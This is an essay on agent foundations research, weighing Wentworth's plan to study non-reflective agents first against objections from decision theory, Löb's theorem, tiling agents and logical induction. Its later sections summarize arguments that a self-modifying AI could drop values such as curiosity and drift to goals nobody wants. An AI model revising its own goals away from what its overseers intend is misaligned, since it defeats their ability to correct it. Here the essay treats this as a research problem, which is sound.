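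This may not fully close the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators would agree even if their designers had never been in contact. Under functional decision theory, this counts as a link, but a test for shared details might miss it.

Conversely, two programs might share a large library of code but use it to make unrelated decisions. The leak would then be large, even though neither program's choice would reveal anything about the other's. Shared details are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of link that matters in a Newcomb-like problem.

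### First-person choice and logical uncertainty

One reader of the post objected that choice is inherently first-person. Expected utility theory is about how "you" should choose among your options, and applying it to another agent means guessing what that agent expects from its actions. Even the usual wording of the five-and-ten problem places "you" in a room with two bills and assumes that you could take either. Wentworth, in contrast, was relating one third-person description, the code, to a simpler one, the agent.

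The reader thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to fit first-person choices into a physics described from no one's point of view. They preferred to understand physics in terms of what someone can observe and do. Wentworth called this "a beautiful vision" but said he had been trying to remove the first person from the theory. He was looking for a third-person interpretation of probability and had started to consider whether selection processes could explain why agents maximize utility.

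The twin prisoner's dilemma suggests that the objection is serious. An outside observer sees the twins' choices as two events with a known correlation and can predict both without deciding anything. Only someone about to act has to decide whether to rely on that correlation. A theory of selection might show which kinds of agents tend to survive, but Wentworth's post does not develop one.

A second reader doubted that Wentworth could postpone the problem of logical uncertainty. Wentworth answered that people mostly use abstractions because they never had the details. When he runs a Python script, he does not know what the transistors in his computer are doing. The reader replied that someone who knew the details and ignored them would end up with the same model, and could use it the same way to plan and reason about counterfactuals. Wentworth denied that any contradictory details have to be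 ignored, saying that an agent model is valid for some questions and not for others.

His reply works well for the transistors but less well for an agent that has read its own code, because the agent most needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and the code rules out all but one of its actions.

### Why information theory cannot represent the choice

Let C be an agent's code, X its input and Y its output. If the program is deterministic, C and X together determine Y, so

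H(Y|C,X) = 0

Entropy, like the rest of standard probability theory, does not represent logical uncertainty. According to information theory, an agent that knows its code and input has no uncertainty about its choice, even if it is still deciding. Similarly, Alexei, the gamer that Demski and Garrabrant describe, is never unsure what a known game will do in response to a given series of button presses.

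The other quantities in the theory of natural latents are built from entropy, so they have the same limitation. For any variable Z,

I(Y;Z|C,X) ≤ H(Y|C,X) = 0

Now let Z be the other copy's choice. The two choices are certain to match, but they count as independent for an agent that knows the code and input. The leak between the copies' code is also zero for that agent, though it was 3 bits for an observer who did not know which of eight programs the copies were running. The copies in Wentworth's example start with full knowledge of the setup. If that includes their own code, one box per copy passes his test, and his argument for a single box fails.

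The agent also cannot choose by treating its act as evidence of what the other copy will do. If its code will make it cooperate, the probability that the other copy cooperates given that this one defects is undefined, zero divided by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Ordinary counterfactuals do not have this difficulty. In *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, Wentworth discusses an electrical circuit, where someone who wonders what would happen with a different resistor can swap the resistor and see. He thinks that which counterfactuals to support is mainly a choice about the model, although some sets of questions require much less information than others. But no experiment like swapping the resistor can show what would happen if a deterministic program gave a different output, because the same code always gives the same output on the same input. For an agent that knows its code,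 a world in which it acts differently is therefore "logically incoherent", as *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* puts it.

Philosophers face a similar problem about people in a deterministic universe. According to *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022), standard theories imply that if you had chosen differently, either a law of nature would have been broken or the universe would have begun differently. An agent that holds its code and input fixed cannot appeal to either possibility, because its choice would differ only if a mathematical result were different.

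An agent could make itself uncertain again by ignoring some of what it knows. Wentworth suggested something like this, in which the agent might throw away information about its own behavior and replace it with other information. But the result depends on what the agent ignores.

Suppose the agent remembers that both copies run the same program but forgets whether that program cooperates or defects. Its choice is then perfect evidence about the other copy's choice, and an evidential agent cooperates because it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it instead forgets each copy's choice separately and treats the two choices as independent coin tosses, it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

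To cooperate, the agent has to remember that the programs are the same. The derivation claim would be much stronger if a theory of abstraction gave an independent reason to keep that fact and discard the others. Wentworth had not worked out how to make the replacement.

### The version for Solomonoff inductors

The version of the theory of natural latents in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* does not use entropy, so it might seem to avoid the problem. The post is about idealized reasoners that look for the shortest programs that could have produced their data. It explains how two such reasoners could agree on a category of drinks after very few examples. In its story, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink, the bartender checks the order by pointing to a picture of the same drink on the menu, and the customer receives what they expected.

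It does this with Kolmogorov complexity, K(y|z), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y when given z. Mediation and redundancy become conditions on description length. If two reasoners each find a summary that meets both conditions, a short program can convert either summary into the other.

This version does not escape the limit. Given an agent's code and input, one can produce its output with the instruction "run this code on this input". So

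K(Y|C,X) ≤ k

where k is the length of that instruction. The bound is the same whether the code takes a second or a billion years to run, because Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time.

Theorists have also defined a time-limited form of Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps. With this measure, a long output could count as hard to predict if the agent's code took too long to run. But the measure would still be of little use for a choice between two actions. Very short programs can print "cooperate" or "defect" almost at once, so both actions have low complexity. An agent that is unsure which action it will take needs probabilities for the two, and these have to come from something like logical induction.

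### Putting the decision before the prediction

Garrabrant has also tried to use abstraction to solve decision problems, but by changing the order of events. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, yet the decision can seem to come first because the prediction depends on it. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant takes this as a hint that there is a "logical" time as well as a physical one.

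Combining the two kinds of time can create loops. An agent chooses an action because of its consequences, and the action then causes those consequences. Garrabrant hopes to remove these loops by separating rough descriptions from detailed ones. The agent's rough model of the consequences comes before its choice, and the choice comes before the full physical consequences. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the predictor fills the boxes.

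Computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams do not handle this well. Their arrows run from causes to effects. A detailed description determines the rough one, so the arrow would naturally run from the detailed description to the rough one, the opposite of the order Garrabrant wants. Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics also work poorly when some variables completely determine others.

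### What finite factored sets settle in Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant's alternative is the finite factored set. It starts with a finite set of possible worlds, and each variable is a question about which world is the real one. Some questions are chosen as basic and called factors. Every combination of answers to them must pick out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that is enough to determine it. Garrabrant then defines two relations:

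- X is before Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's history.
- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factors in common.

A rough version of a variable never requires more factors than a detailed version, so it never comes later. This lets Garrabrant order the two versions, which Pearl's diagrams could not do.

For example, one can model Newcomb's problem with three factors: whether the agent decides to take one box or two, whether the predictor makes an error, and which hand the agent uses. Each factor has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds. The variables have these histories:

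- The decision has the history {decision}.
- The contents of box B have the history {decision, error}.
- The full physical action has the history {decision, hand}.

The decision therefore comes before both the contents and the full action, and there is no loop. If the agent varies its decision and holds the other factors fixed, taking one box has the higher expected payoff, so it takes one.

But we can also factor the same eight worlds using the contents of box B, the predictor's error and the hand as the basic questions. The contents then have the history {contents} and the decision has {contents, error}, so the contents come first. If the agent holds the contents fixed, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. Changing the decision would then change whether the predictor was right, which is how a defender of taking both boxes sees the problem.

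Statistics can sometimes show which of these models is better, because the factors have to be independent of one another. Suppose 70% of agents take one box, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Errors are then independent of decisions but not of contents, since the predictor is wrong about 0.4% of the time when box B is full and 2.3% of the time when it is empty. Only the model that puts the decision first fits. This improves on Wentworth's test because data can count against a particular way of describing the problem.

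A causal decision theorist could still accept that model. They could say that the agent's disposition, which the predictor detected earlier, is what comes before the contents, and that the agent can no longer choose it. The statistics do not show which variable the agent controls when it acts, so the objection about first-person choice applies here too.

In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Filan asked what detail a real choice could contain that a perfect prediction of it lacks. Garrabrant answered that in this case there is one variable, what the agent does, which determines both how the predictor fills the boxes and which boxes the agent takes. Different levels of detail are needed when the agent can also partly simulate the predictor, because the agent might then see a prediction of its own action and do the opposite. Any such prediction must leave something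 out, since a complete record of the agent's computation can't fit inside that computation.

The same reasoning gives a simpler way to handle copies. Garrabrant regards a variable as just the information it carries. If two copies make the same choice in every possible world, their choices are a single variable, and the modeler doesn't need to compare their code. But this depends on which worlds the modeler counts as possible. If the copies choose differently in some of them, their choices are two variables, and the modeler still has to explain how they are related.

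Factored sets also help explain why some counterfactuals are unclear. In the model that puts the decision first, "if box B had been full" could mean the agent had decided differently or the predictor had made an error. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history, which is true of the decision but not of the box's contents.

Observation has a similar definition. An agent observes a fact only if its choice is orthogonal to that fact and, when the fact is false, does not affect anything the agent cares about. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an agent that sees the million dollars has not observed it in this sense, because the contents depend on its choice. This definition is close to the idea behind updatelessness, which is to choose the policy that looked best before an observation and keep to it afterwards.

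The difficulty remains for an agent that knows its own code. If the set contains only worlds consistent with the code and input, the agent takes the same action in all of them, so its decision has an empty history and is orthogonal to everything, including itself. The set has to include logically impossible worlds to give the decision a useful place in the order of events, so the agent again needs some account of logical uncertainty.

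Garrabrant had hoped to infer logical causes from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to mathematical statements. Factored sets seem much closer to allowing this than Pearl's diagrams, but they are "still far from ready". One obstacle appears even with two fair coins. The first coin is independent of the second and of whether the two match, but those two facts together determine it. In a factored set, a variable orthogonal to each of two others must be orthogonal to the pair, so no choice of factors can represent all of these independences.

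Garrabrant expects this pattern to turn up often in logical induction. It also appears in Newcomb's problem if exactly half the agents take one box. The predictor's errors are then independent of the decision alone and of the contents alone, but not of the two together, and both models fit the statistics equally well.

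## The objection that self-reference is the hard part

Wentworth thinks researchers should understand agents that do not reflect before they study agents that reason about themselves, such as those that read their own code. Critics doubt that this order will work, because self-reference may change what the theory has to look like.

In the comments on Wentworth's first plan in December 2021, Garrabrant responded to Wentworth's complaint that MIRI had studied agents too narrowly. Garrabrant pointed out that MIRI had replaced almost all its theorists twice since 2001, yet each group had ended up pursuing roughly what Wentworth was pursuing. Garrabrant then suggested that the difference might be that Wentworth studies agents of every kind, while MIRI studies reflective agents, a class that includes people and may exclude bacteria. That raised the question of whether reflection would be central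 to an AI that rapidly improves itself.

Wentworth agreed that reflection would be "pretty central", but expected it to be "way easier to analyze" once researchers had sorted out the non-reflective foundations. By foundations he meant an account of how a small model can support reliable reasoning about a large world, how such a model produces counterfactuals, and how something like a boundary between agent and world appears. He admitted that an outsider would have good reasons to expect the opposite, since logic and computer science are full of impossibility results about self-reference. He also said that if he had thought reflection was the main constraint, his own work would have looked much more like MIRI's.

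Despite their disagreement, Garrabrant endorsed Wentworth's program and expected progress on abstraction to have "huge consequences" for how people think about reflection. MIRI had shifted its focus from reflection in 2014 to embedded agents and then to abstraction. Garrabrant's main warning was about the speed of progress. He argued that the two programs had such similar targets that Wentworth should lower his hopes at least as much as if MIRI had spent half as long on his exact program and made as little progress. Garrabrant did not consider this a large correction, because only about four publicly visible researchers had worked on the subject at MIRI at any one time over the previous decade.

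Another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, asked Wentworth whether he would count it as progress if someone instantly solved all of MIRI's problems. Wentworth said he would expect a lot of general theory to come with the solutions. If someone solved the tiling problem without improving the foundations, he would suspect the solution and expect it to fail in practice. He would not have that worry about a foundational result that left tiling unsolved. He thinks researchers can understand a bacterium's agency without fully understanding a person's, but not the reverse. Garrabrant agreed. Wentworth clearly states the prerequisite claim here, but he doesn't say how much work on reflection would remain once the foundations were in place.

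Garrabrant was less sure that a bacterium is free of reflection. It behaves much like a process searching for actions that would be good if that same process chose them. This description already refers to itself, though nothing in the cell's machinery seems to work that way. Wentworth answered that evolution builds some self-reference into what both bacteria and people are selected for, but that people also have an explicit model of themselves within their model of the world.

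### Two levels of self-reference

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth divides the problem into two levels. At level 1, an agent's model includes a copy of itself. At level 2, the agent considers changing how it makes models.

His example for level 1 is a traffic map. If Google recommends the same quick road to everyone, the road fills up and the recommendation turns out wrong. Suppose 1,000 drivers can use either of two roads, and each road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If the map forecasts 20 minutes for one road and sends everyone down it, the trip takes 30 minutes. If it picks a road at random for each driver, about 500 take each, and a forecast of 25 minutes comes true.

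Wentworth concludes that a map of a world that contains the map will sometimes need to randomize, as players do in games like rock-paper-scissors. Finding the best way to randomize requires a rule for scoring maps. He expects that rule to come from the theory of ordinary maps, which do not affect what they describe, and this is one of his main reasons for starting with them. He thinks a map can contain itself without being infinitely large, since it can store a pointer to itself, as data structures often do.

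Level 2 is harder because the agent has to use its old way of making models to judge a new one, with no outside check that the old way was sound. Its goals are also stated in terms of the old model.

His later account of tiling follows the same approach. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he wants a procedure that finds whether, and where, anything in a detailed physics simulation reliably copies itself. The procedure would have to accept copies that differ in some of their atoms. He guessed that 80% of this problem was saying what makes one thing a copy of another.

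Other researchers use the word "tiling" for a problem about choice. *seeking collaborators* describes a project on tiling agents, and gives the problem as working out when one agent will deliberately modify its successor, or more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. An agent might know its successor is an exact copy and still have no grounds for trusting it. For agents that act on proofs, this follows from Löb's theorem.

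### Why a system cannot prove that it is trustworthy

After Gödel studied sentences that assert their own unprovability, the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb's answer led to Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, traces it to four ingredients, all of which ordinary systems of arithmetic have. Here □A means "the system can prove A".

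- If the system proves A, it also proves □A, because it can check its own proof.
- The system can prove that it combines results correctly: if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- The system can prove that its checking always works: if □A, then □□A.
- The system can express sentences that refer to themselves.

Now suppose the system can prove that it is trustworthy about some statement P, meaning it can prove □P → P ("if P is provable in the system, then P is true").

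1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if the system can prove S, then P". In symbols, S ↔ (□S → P).
2. If the system can prove S, it can prove □S → P, since that is what S amounts to. It can also prove □S, by checking the proof. Putting these together, it can prove P. The system can follow this argument itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, the system proves □S → P.
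4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S.
5. It can therefore prove □S, and by step 3 it can prove P.

A formal system to which Löb's theorem applies can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If it proves this for the false statement 0 = 1, it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true would still say that if it is provable, it is true. But if a formal system could prove that statement about a false conjecture, it would also prove the conjecture. The paper proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so limiting an agent's search time does not by itself avoid the problem.

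Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other instead of each waiting forever for the other. Let P be "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would make both cooperate, so □P → P holds, and Löb's theorem then supplies a proof of P. The same paper shows that this also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, if that length is large enough. None of this reasoning relies on a model that summarizes a larger world, which suggests that at least some questions about self-reference have answers that a theory of abstraction would not supply.

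### A bacterium and a reasoner

Wentworth's view of tiling works well for a bacterium that divides. The daughter cells differ from the parent in many small ways, and an observer needs some principle for ignoring most of these differences. A theory of abstraction could provide one by identifying the information that parent and daughter share. Once the observer can say what counts as a copy, much of the remaining work is measuring things such as how often copying fails and which failures survive. Trust is not an issue because the parent does not have to approve its daughters.

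Bacteria can also tolerate many failures. Suppose each division preserves some useful trait with probability 99.9%. After 1,000 divisions, any single line of descent has about a 37% chance of having kept the trait throughout. The trait can remain common in the population if cells that lose it leave fewer descendants. An AI that rewrites itself 1,000 times has no such protection if it is the only one of its kind, so it would need to judge each successor in advance.

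Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a reasoner in that position, adapting cases from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine may take a certain action only after verifying a statement A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system and reports any proof of A. The assistant later reports that it has found a proof.

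The machine still cannot act, because it has established only that A is provable in the system, and Löb's theorem prevents it from inferring in general that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the proof will pass. The same problem arises with its own reasoning, since it may have a short argument that a proof of A exists when the proof itself is too long for any computer to write out.

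In this example the machine has no difficulty recognizing a copy, because it designed the assistant and knows for certain that the two reason identically. If defining a copy were 80% of the tiling problem, this machine would have solved most of it, yet it cannot use the assistant's work. Wentworth's estimate is plausible for bacteria, but for a machine that must approve its successors, solving the copying problem does nothing to remove the Löbian obstacle.

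One repair is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. This handles the assistant's case, but Weaver shows that others remain. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either one, though either would be enough reason to act. It might also prove that it can verify some condition for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, yet be unable to prove that the condition holds for all numbers.

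Weaver's own solution replaces proof with the broader notion of a statement the machine is entitled to assert. In the resulting system, the machine can show that it is entitled to assert everything it proves. The system is consistent if the arithmetic axioms it starts from are true. However, it does not include the general rule that whatever the machine is entitled to assert is true. It also does not assume that the machine either is or is not entitled to assert a given statement.

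### Trust without proof

Wentworth could reply that this problem arises only for machines that act only on proof, and he did criticize MIRI for studying such machines. He would be partly right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. The paper sketches some first results of that kind.

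The paper defines trust as follows: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones when the possible modifications include some that would remove the property.

This definition also provides a test for decision theories. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes. But if it can rewrite itself before the prediction, it expects to earn far more by becoming an agent that takes one box. It would therefore rewrite itself, which means it does not trust its later self. This argument needs no theory of abstraction.

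Demski and colleagues mainly study updateless agents, which choose whatever response would have looked best before they observed anything. If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behavior. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits, or it could pretend to do so and then behave as though it had. If the results are the same, the robot gains nothing from the rewiring. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one.

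A more realistic agent works out each response when it needs it, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round, and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

Let q be the probability the agent assigns to pressing red in the other round, whichever button it presses now. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars. If q is more than two thirds, the agent presses red. It may do this in both rounds and receive $5 when it could have had $10.

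The agent knows that the other chooser is itself, running the same program. It errs because it doubts what that program will do given a slightly different observation. If the experimenter did not say which round it was, the two choices would be a single response to a single observation, and the agent would press green. Wentworth's question about what counts as the same thing therefore has some bearing on the problem. But knowing that both choices come from the same program is not enough, because a program can respond differently to different inputs.

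To prove that this second kind of agent tiles, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces such coordination problems. They concede that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and they look for assumptions that would make it reason about its decisions more realistically.

The results also assume a list of observations, a list of actions and a clear definition of outward behavior. An embedded agent has no such clean boundary. A robot that solders its circuits also heats them and uses up solder, and someone has to decide which of these effects matter. This fits Wentworth's asymmetry, since a tiling theorem will be hard to apply to a physical machine until researchers can say where the machine ends and what it is doing. But even a complete answer to those questions would not show that the machine should trust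 its later decisions.

### What kind of thing a belief is

Demski raises a different worry in his comments on the 2019 post, that a theory built for agents without self-reference might be the wrong theory to extend. It seems reasonable to treat ordinary statements as either true or false, with some allowance for vagueness. The sentence "this sentence is not true" cannot be either, so a logic for agents that talk about themselves may need a different notion of truth.

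Demski thinks something similar may happen to probability. A driver might assign a 50% chance to a road being clear because they haven't checked, and a traffic report would remove that uncertainty. In a case like the traffic map, a forecaster may have to randomize because any definite forecast would make itself false, and more information about the roads would not help. Demski suggests that these two uses of probability may be fundamentally different, and that the notion of abstraction may have to change in the same way.

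Ahrenbach's work provides an example of such a change. The standard logic of belief assumes, among other things, that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that when the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. These assumptions cause no trouble for an agent that thinks only about the outside world, but they lead to a contradiction if the agent can also form the sentence used in Löb's proof. The agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, so it believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it then believes 0 = 1, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

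Ahrenbach finds that the most popular logics of knowledge fail in a similar way, and argues that banning self-referential sentences would make the logics unsuitable for humans, who can understand such sentences. The alternative is to weaken the logics' assumptions. A researcher who started with non-reflective agents would have had no reason to weaken them, and would have had to rebuild the theory later.

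Self-reference may also affect how one scores a map. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. An announcement that the bank is safe might have come true as well. A rule that rewards only accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, even though one ruins people. Demski warned of such self-fulfilling prophecies and doubted Wentworth's hope that researchers could reuse the scoring rule from the ordinary case. An agent might, for instance, improve its score by making the world easier to predict.

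Demski allowed that someone might find the right theory by studying the ordinary case alone, if they paid very close attention to what seemed right or wrong. But without self-reference, a theorist can choose from many "tempting simplifications". The self-referential cases rule most of them out, so thinking about those cases early helps guide the theorist.

Wentworth agreed that the question about beliefs pointed to the right problem, though he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought the field lacked an interpretation of probability covering both ignorance and a player's deliberate randomness in a game, and he expected abstraction to provide it. As evidence, he offered a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and wants to forget the total while remembering as much else as possible.

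In a method worked out by a reader, suppose the dice show 3 and 5, for a total of 8. For each of the other ten possible totals, the person picks a random roll with that total, then stores all eleven rolls without marking the real one. Anyone who later reads the list and knows how it was made learns nothing about the total, but still learns about 1.9 bits about the dice, since 25 of the 36 possible rolls are not on the list.

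In this puzzle the dice player has to randomize their own beliefs because they are throwing information away, with no self-reference involved. That gives Wentworth some reason to hope for a single account of both cases, but he did not show that they are the same. The dice player randomizes to hide a fact, while the traffic map randomizes so that its forecast does not make itself false.

Demski also offered two examples in favor of Wentworth's order of work. Logical induction, the market-based method for handling logical uncertainty, turned out to have good self-referential properties even though its designers had been aiming at other things. The philosopher Hartry Field studied vague terms such as "heap" and ended up with a theory of sentences that refer to their own truth. However, logical induction required leaving the usual Bayesian framework, and Field's theory required leaving classical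 logic. The mathematics of natural latents mostly stays within standard probability theory, which cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about its own output when the agent knows its code and input. These examples suggest that researchers could start with abstraction and reach self-reference later, but might have to change the foundations on the way.

### Agents that act once and agents that learn

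Demski and Wentworth also disagreed about what an agent is. Wentworth pictured an agent as a circuit that takes in information, calculates for a while and produces a decision. Demski compared one to a flow through a fluid and thought learning was essential to it.

An agent with limited computing power cannot expect to get any particular decision right. It may not have worked out what follows from its beliefs, or learned how to respond to that kind of situation. A theory can reasonably require only that the agent tends to improve. On this view, whether an agent is rational depends on how it changes over time, and cannot be judged from its state at a single moment.

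Demski also objected to decision problems that leave out how the agent got into its situation. Evolutionary theorists can calculate which mixtures of strategies would be stable without knowing which of them a population would ever reach, and some populations cycle without settling on any. An agent that appeared from nowhere, acted intelligently once and vanished would be very strange. Real agents come from processes such as evolution or training, and Demski suspected that agent-like machinery is always produced by some learning process. Demski also argued that the danger from advanced AI looks more like a failure of delegation, which unfolds over time, than like a single bad decision.

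Wentworth accepted much of this but still wanted to start with "one-shot" agents and then ask what kinds of process produce a series of them. He gave the example of a cat. Explaining why cats behave as they do requires knowing about evolution, but people could see that cats pursue goals, and could work out what cats want and what they can learn, long before anyone had heard of evolution. He added that a cat has a limited life and learns a limited amount, so a theory of long-run improvement explains little about it. A theory of learning processes would also need to define the agents those processes produce.

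Demski thought this overstated the case, since cats do not get everything right on the first try. Wentworth's own analysis of single-celled organisms had compared them to a learning procedure that improves in small steps, not to an ideal decision-maker. Researchers had also studied the static picture much more, so the easy discoveries were more likely to lie elsewhere. Even so, Demski agreed that it makes sense to explore a point in the simpler setting when possible, and did not think Wentworth was wrong to study abstraction there. Demski also acknowledged that the learning approach tends to describe what happens eventually and to neglect problems with a deadline.

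The cat is a good example of how someone can identify an agent's goals without knowing its history, but it is less useful for reflection. A one-shot agent has no later self, so it never faces the question of whether to trust that self. Wentworth deliberately leaves this question out to make the first stage manageable, so the first stage cannot contain the answer. A researcher would still have to explain why a series of agents, each sensible on its own, should work together, since the agent with the two buttons shows that they may not.

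### Reflection in an AI that changes itself

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to reflection in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that small differences in how AIs choose to change themselves can lead to dramatic differences in the goals those AIs end up pursuing.

Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as an example. A mind may start with a simple habit of exploring whatever is new. Once it is intelligent enough to calculate which investigations are worthwhile, it no longer needs the habit. People have come to value curiosity for its own sake and would want to keep it, but an AI that doesn't value it that way might remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that keeps modifying itself to settle into a "reflective equilibrium", in which its core preferences hardly change any more.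 They see no reason why those preferences would look sensible to people.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* answers the hope that an AI would correct its own bad goals. An AI that can improve itself probably will, but it will judge the improvements by its own standards. The paper points out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder, and is likely to become more dangerous.

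These arguments do not depend on Löb's theorem. An AI could have excellent reasons to trust its successors and still settle on goals that nobody else wants. The arguments do make Wentworth's level 2 more pressing. With a good theory of abstraction, researchers might find the concept of curiosity inside an AI and see what part it plays in the AI's goals. To predict whether the AI will keep that concept, they would also need to know how the AI revises itself. If the AI starts revising itself before anyone understands that process, what researchers learned about its goals may soon be out of date.

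How much this matters for the order of work depends partly on what people need from the first powerful systems. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would remain aligned to the same goals when given the choice to modify itself. The paper leaves open whether people can safely hand useful intellectual work to AI whose alignment lacks this property. If they can, researchers could leave reflection until later and perhaps get help with it from AI systems that do not yet rewrite themselves. If they can't, researchers would need to understand reflection before they could safely get that help, and Wentworth's order would be much riskier.

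## What theories of self-reference show about the order of work

Wentworth expects a good theory of ordinary models to supply most of what theorists need for models that include themselves. The history of several existing mathematical theories of self-reference gives some evidence about whether he is right. In one of them, good behavior under self-reference followed from a requirement about something else, while in others the theorists built it in from the start.

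### Logical induction

Logical induction is the best example of good self-referential behavior that followed from something else. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell shares in it. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs, and every day computer programs called traders decide what to buy and sell.

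A trader exploits the market if, across all the assignments of true and false that the published proofs still allow, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently" means roughly that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem that, for any theorem prover, there is a computable series of prices that meets the criterion.

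A trader can make money without knowing what a statement means. Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. One share of each costs 90 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the trader gains 10 cents per pair. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the reasoner must learn to stop making it to meet the criterion.

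Although the criterion does not mention beliefs about oneself, some of the statements in the market are about the market's own prices, so traders can profit from the reasoner's mistakes about itself too. One such statement is "on day n, the price of this statement is below 80 cents". Traders buy if the price is clearly below 80 cents, since the statement is then true, and sell if it is clearly above, since the statement is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements approach 80 cents as n grows, and end up so close to it that no efficient trader can tell on which side the next one will fall.

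A form of self-trust follows in much the same way. If a statement's price today were reliably lower than its expected price next month, a trader could buy now and sell later. Today's prices therefore come to match the prices the reasoner expects in the future. A stronger version of this result says, roughly, that

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p

If the reasoner considers A unlikely but learns that it will later be more than 95% confident of A, its probability for A rises to at least about 95%. It does not defer to its later self in this way on paradoxes. If A is the sentence "my later probability for A will be below 50%", and the reasoner learns that this probability will be exactly 50%, it concludes that A is false.

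This self-trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because the reasoner treats its later beliefs as good evidence and does not try to prove that they are all true. For any computable function f, a logical inductor that works with ordinary arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction. But part of the old limit remains, because the inductor's probability that arithmetic is consistent in general always stays below 1.

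### How much the designers had to build in

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the prices depend on the orders. If a trader could buy the paradoxical statement whenever it cost less than 80 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's order to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader might order 100 × (0.80 − price) shares. It would buy ten shares at 70 cents, buy one at 79 and sell one at 81. The price can then settle at 80 cents, where the trader orders nothing.

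To price many statements at once, the proof uses a rule that raises the price of any share a trader would buy and lowers the price of any share it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit.

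According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a market could not judge its own prices accurately without some restriction of this kind. They also list introspection among the properties a good reasoner should have, so they had self-reference in mind from the start. Their work supports a modest version of Wentworth's hope. A criterion that does not mention self-reference led to self-trust, but only within a framework that already gave the reasoner a consistent way to think about itself.

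The criterion is also about learning, and has little to do with abstraction. A logical inductor receives only a stream of reports such as "statement 92,305 or statement 19,666 is true". It learns any pattern in them that an efficient trader could use, but the criterion doesn't require a small summary of a large world. In the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Demski offered logical induction as a success of this kind to say that work on abstraction could turn out the same way. That remains possible, although the precedent comes from a different theory.

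### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor's guarantees cover few of the beliefs that a choice requires. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if the theorem were false could sensibly answer that certain unusual curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, assuming it was false led to a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2.

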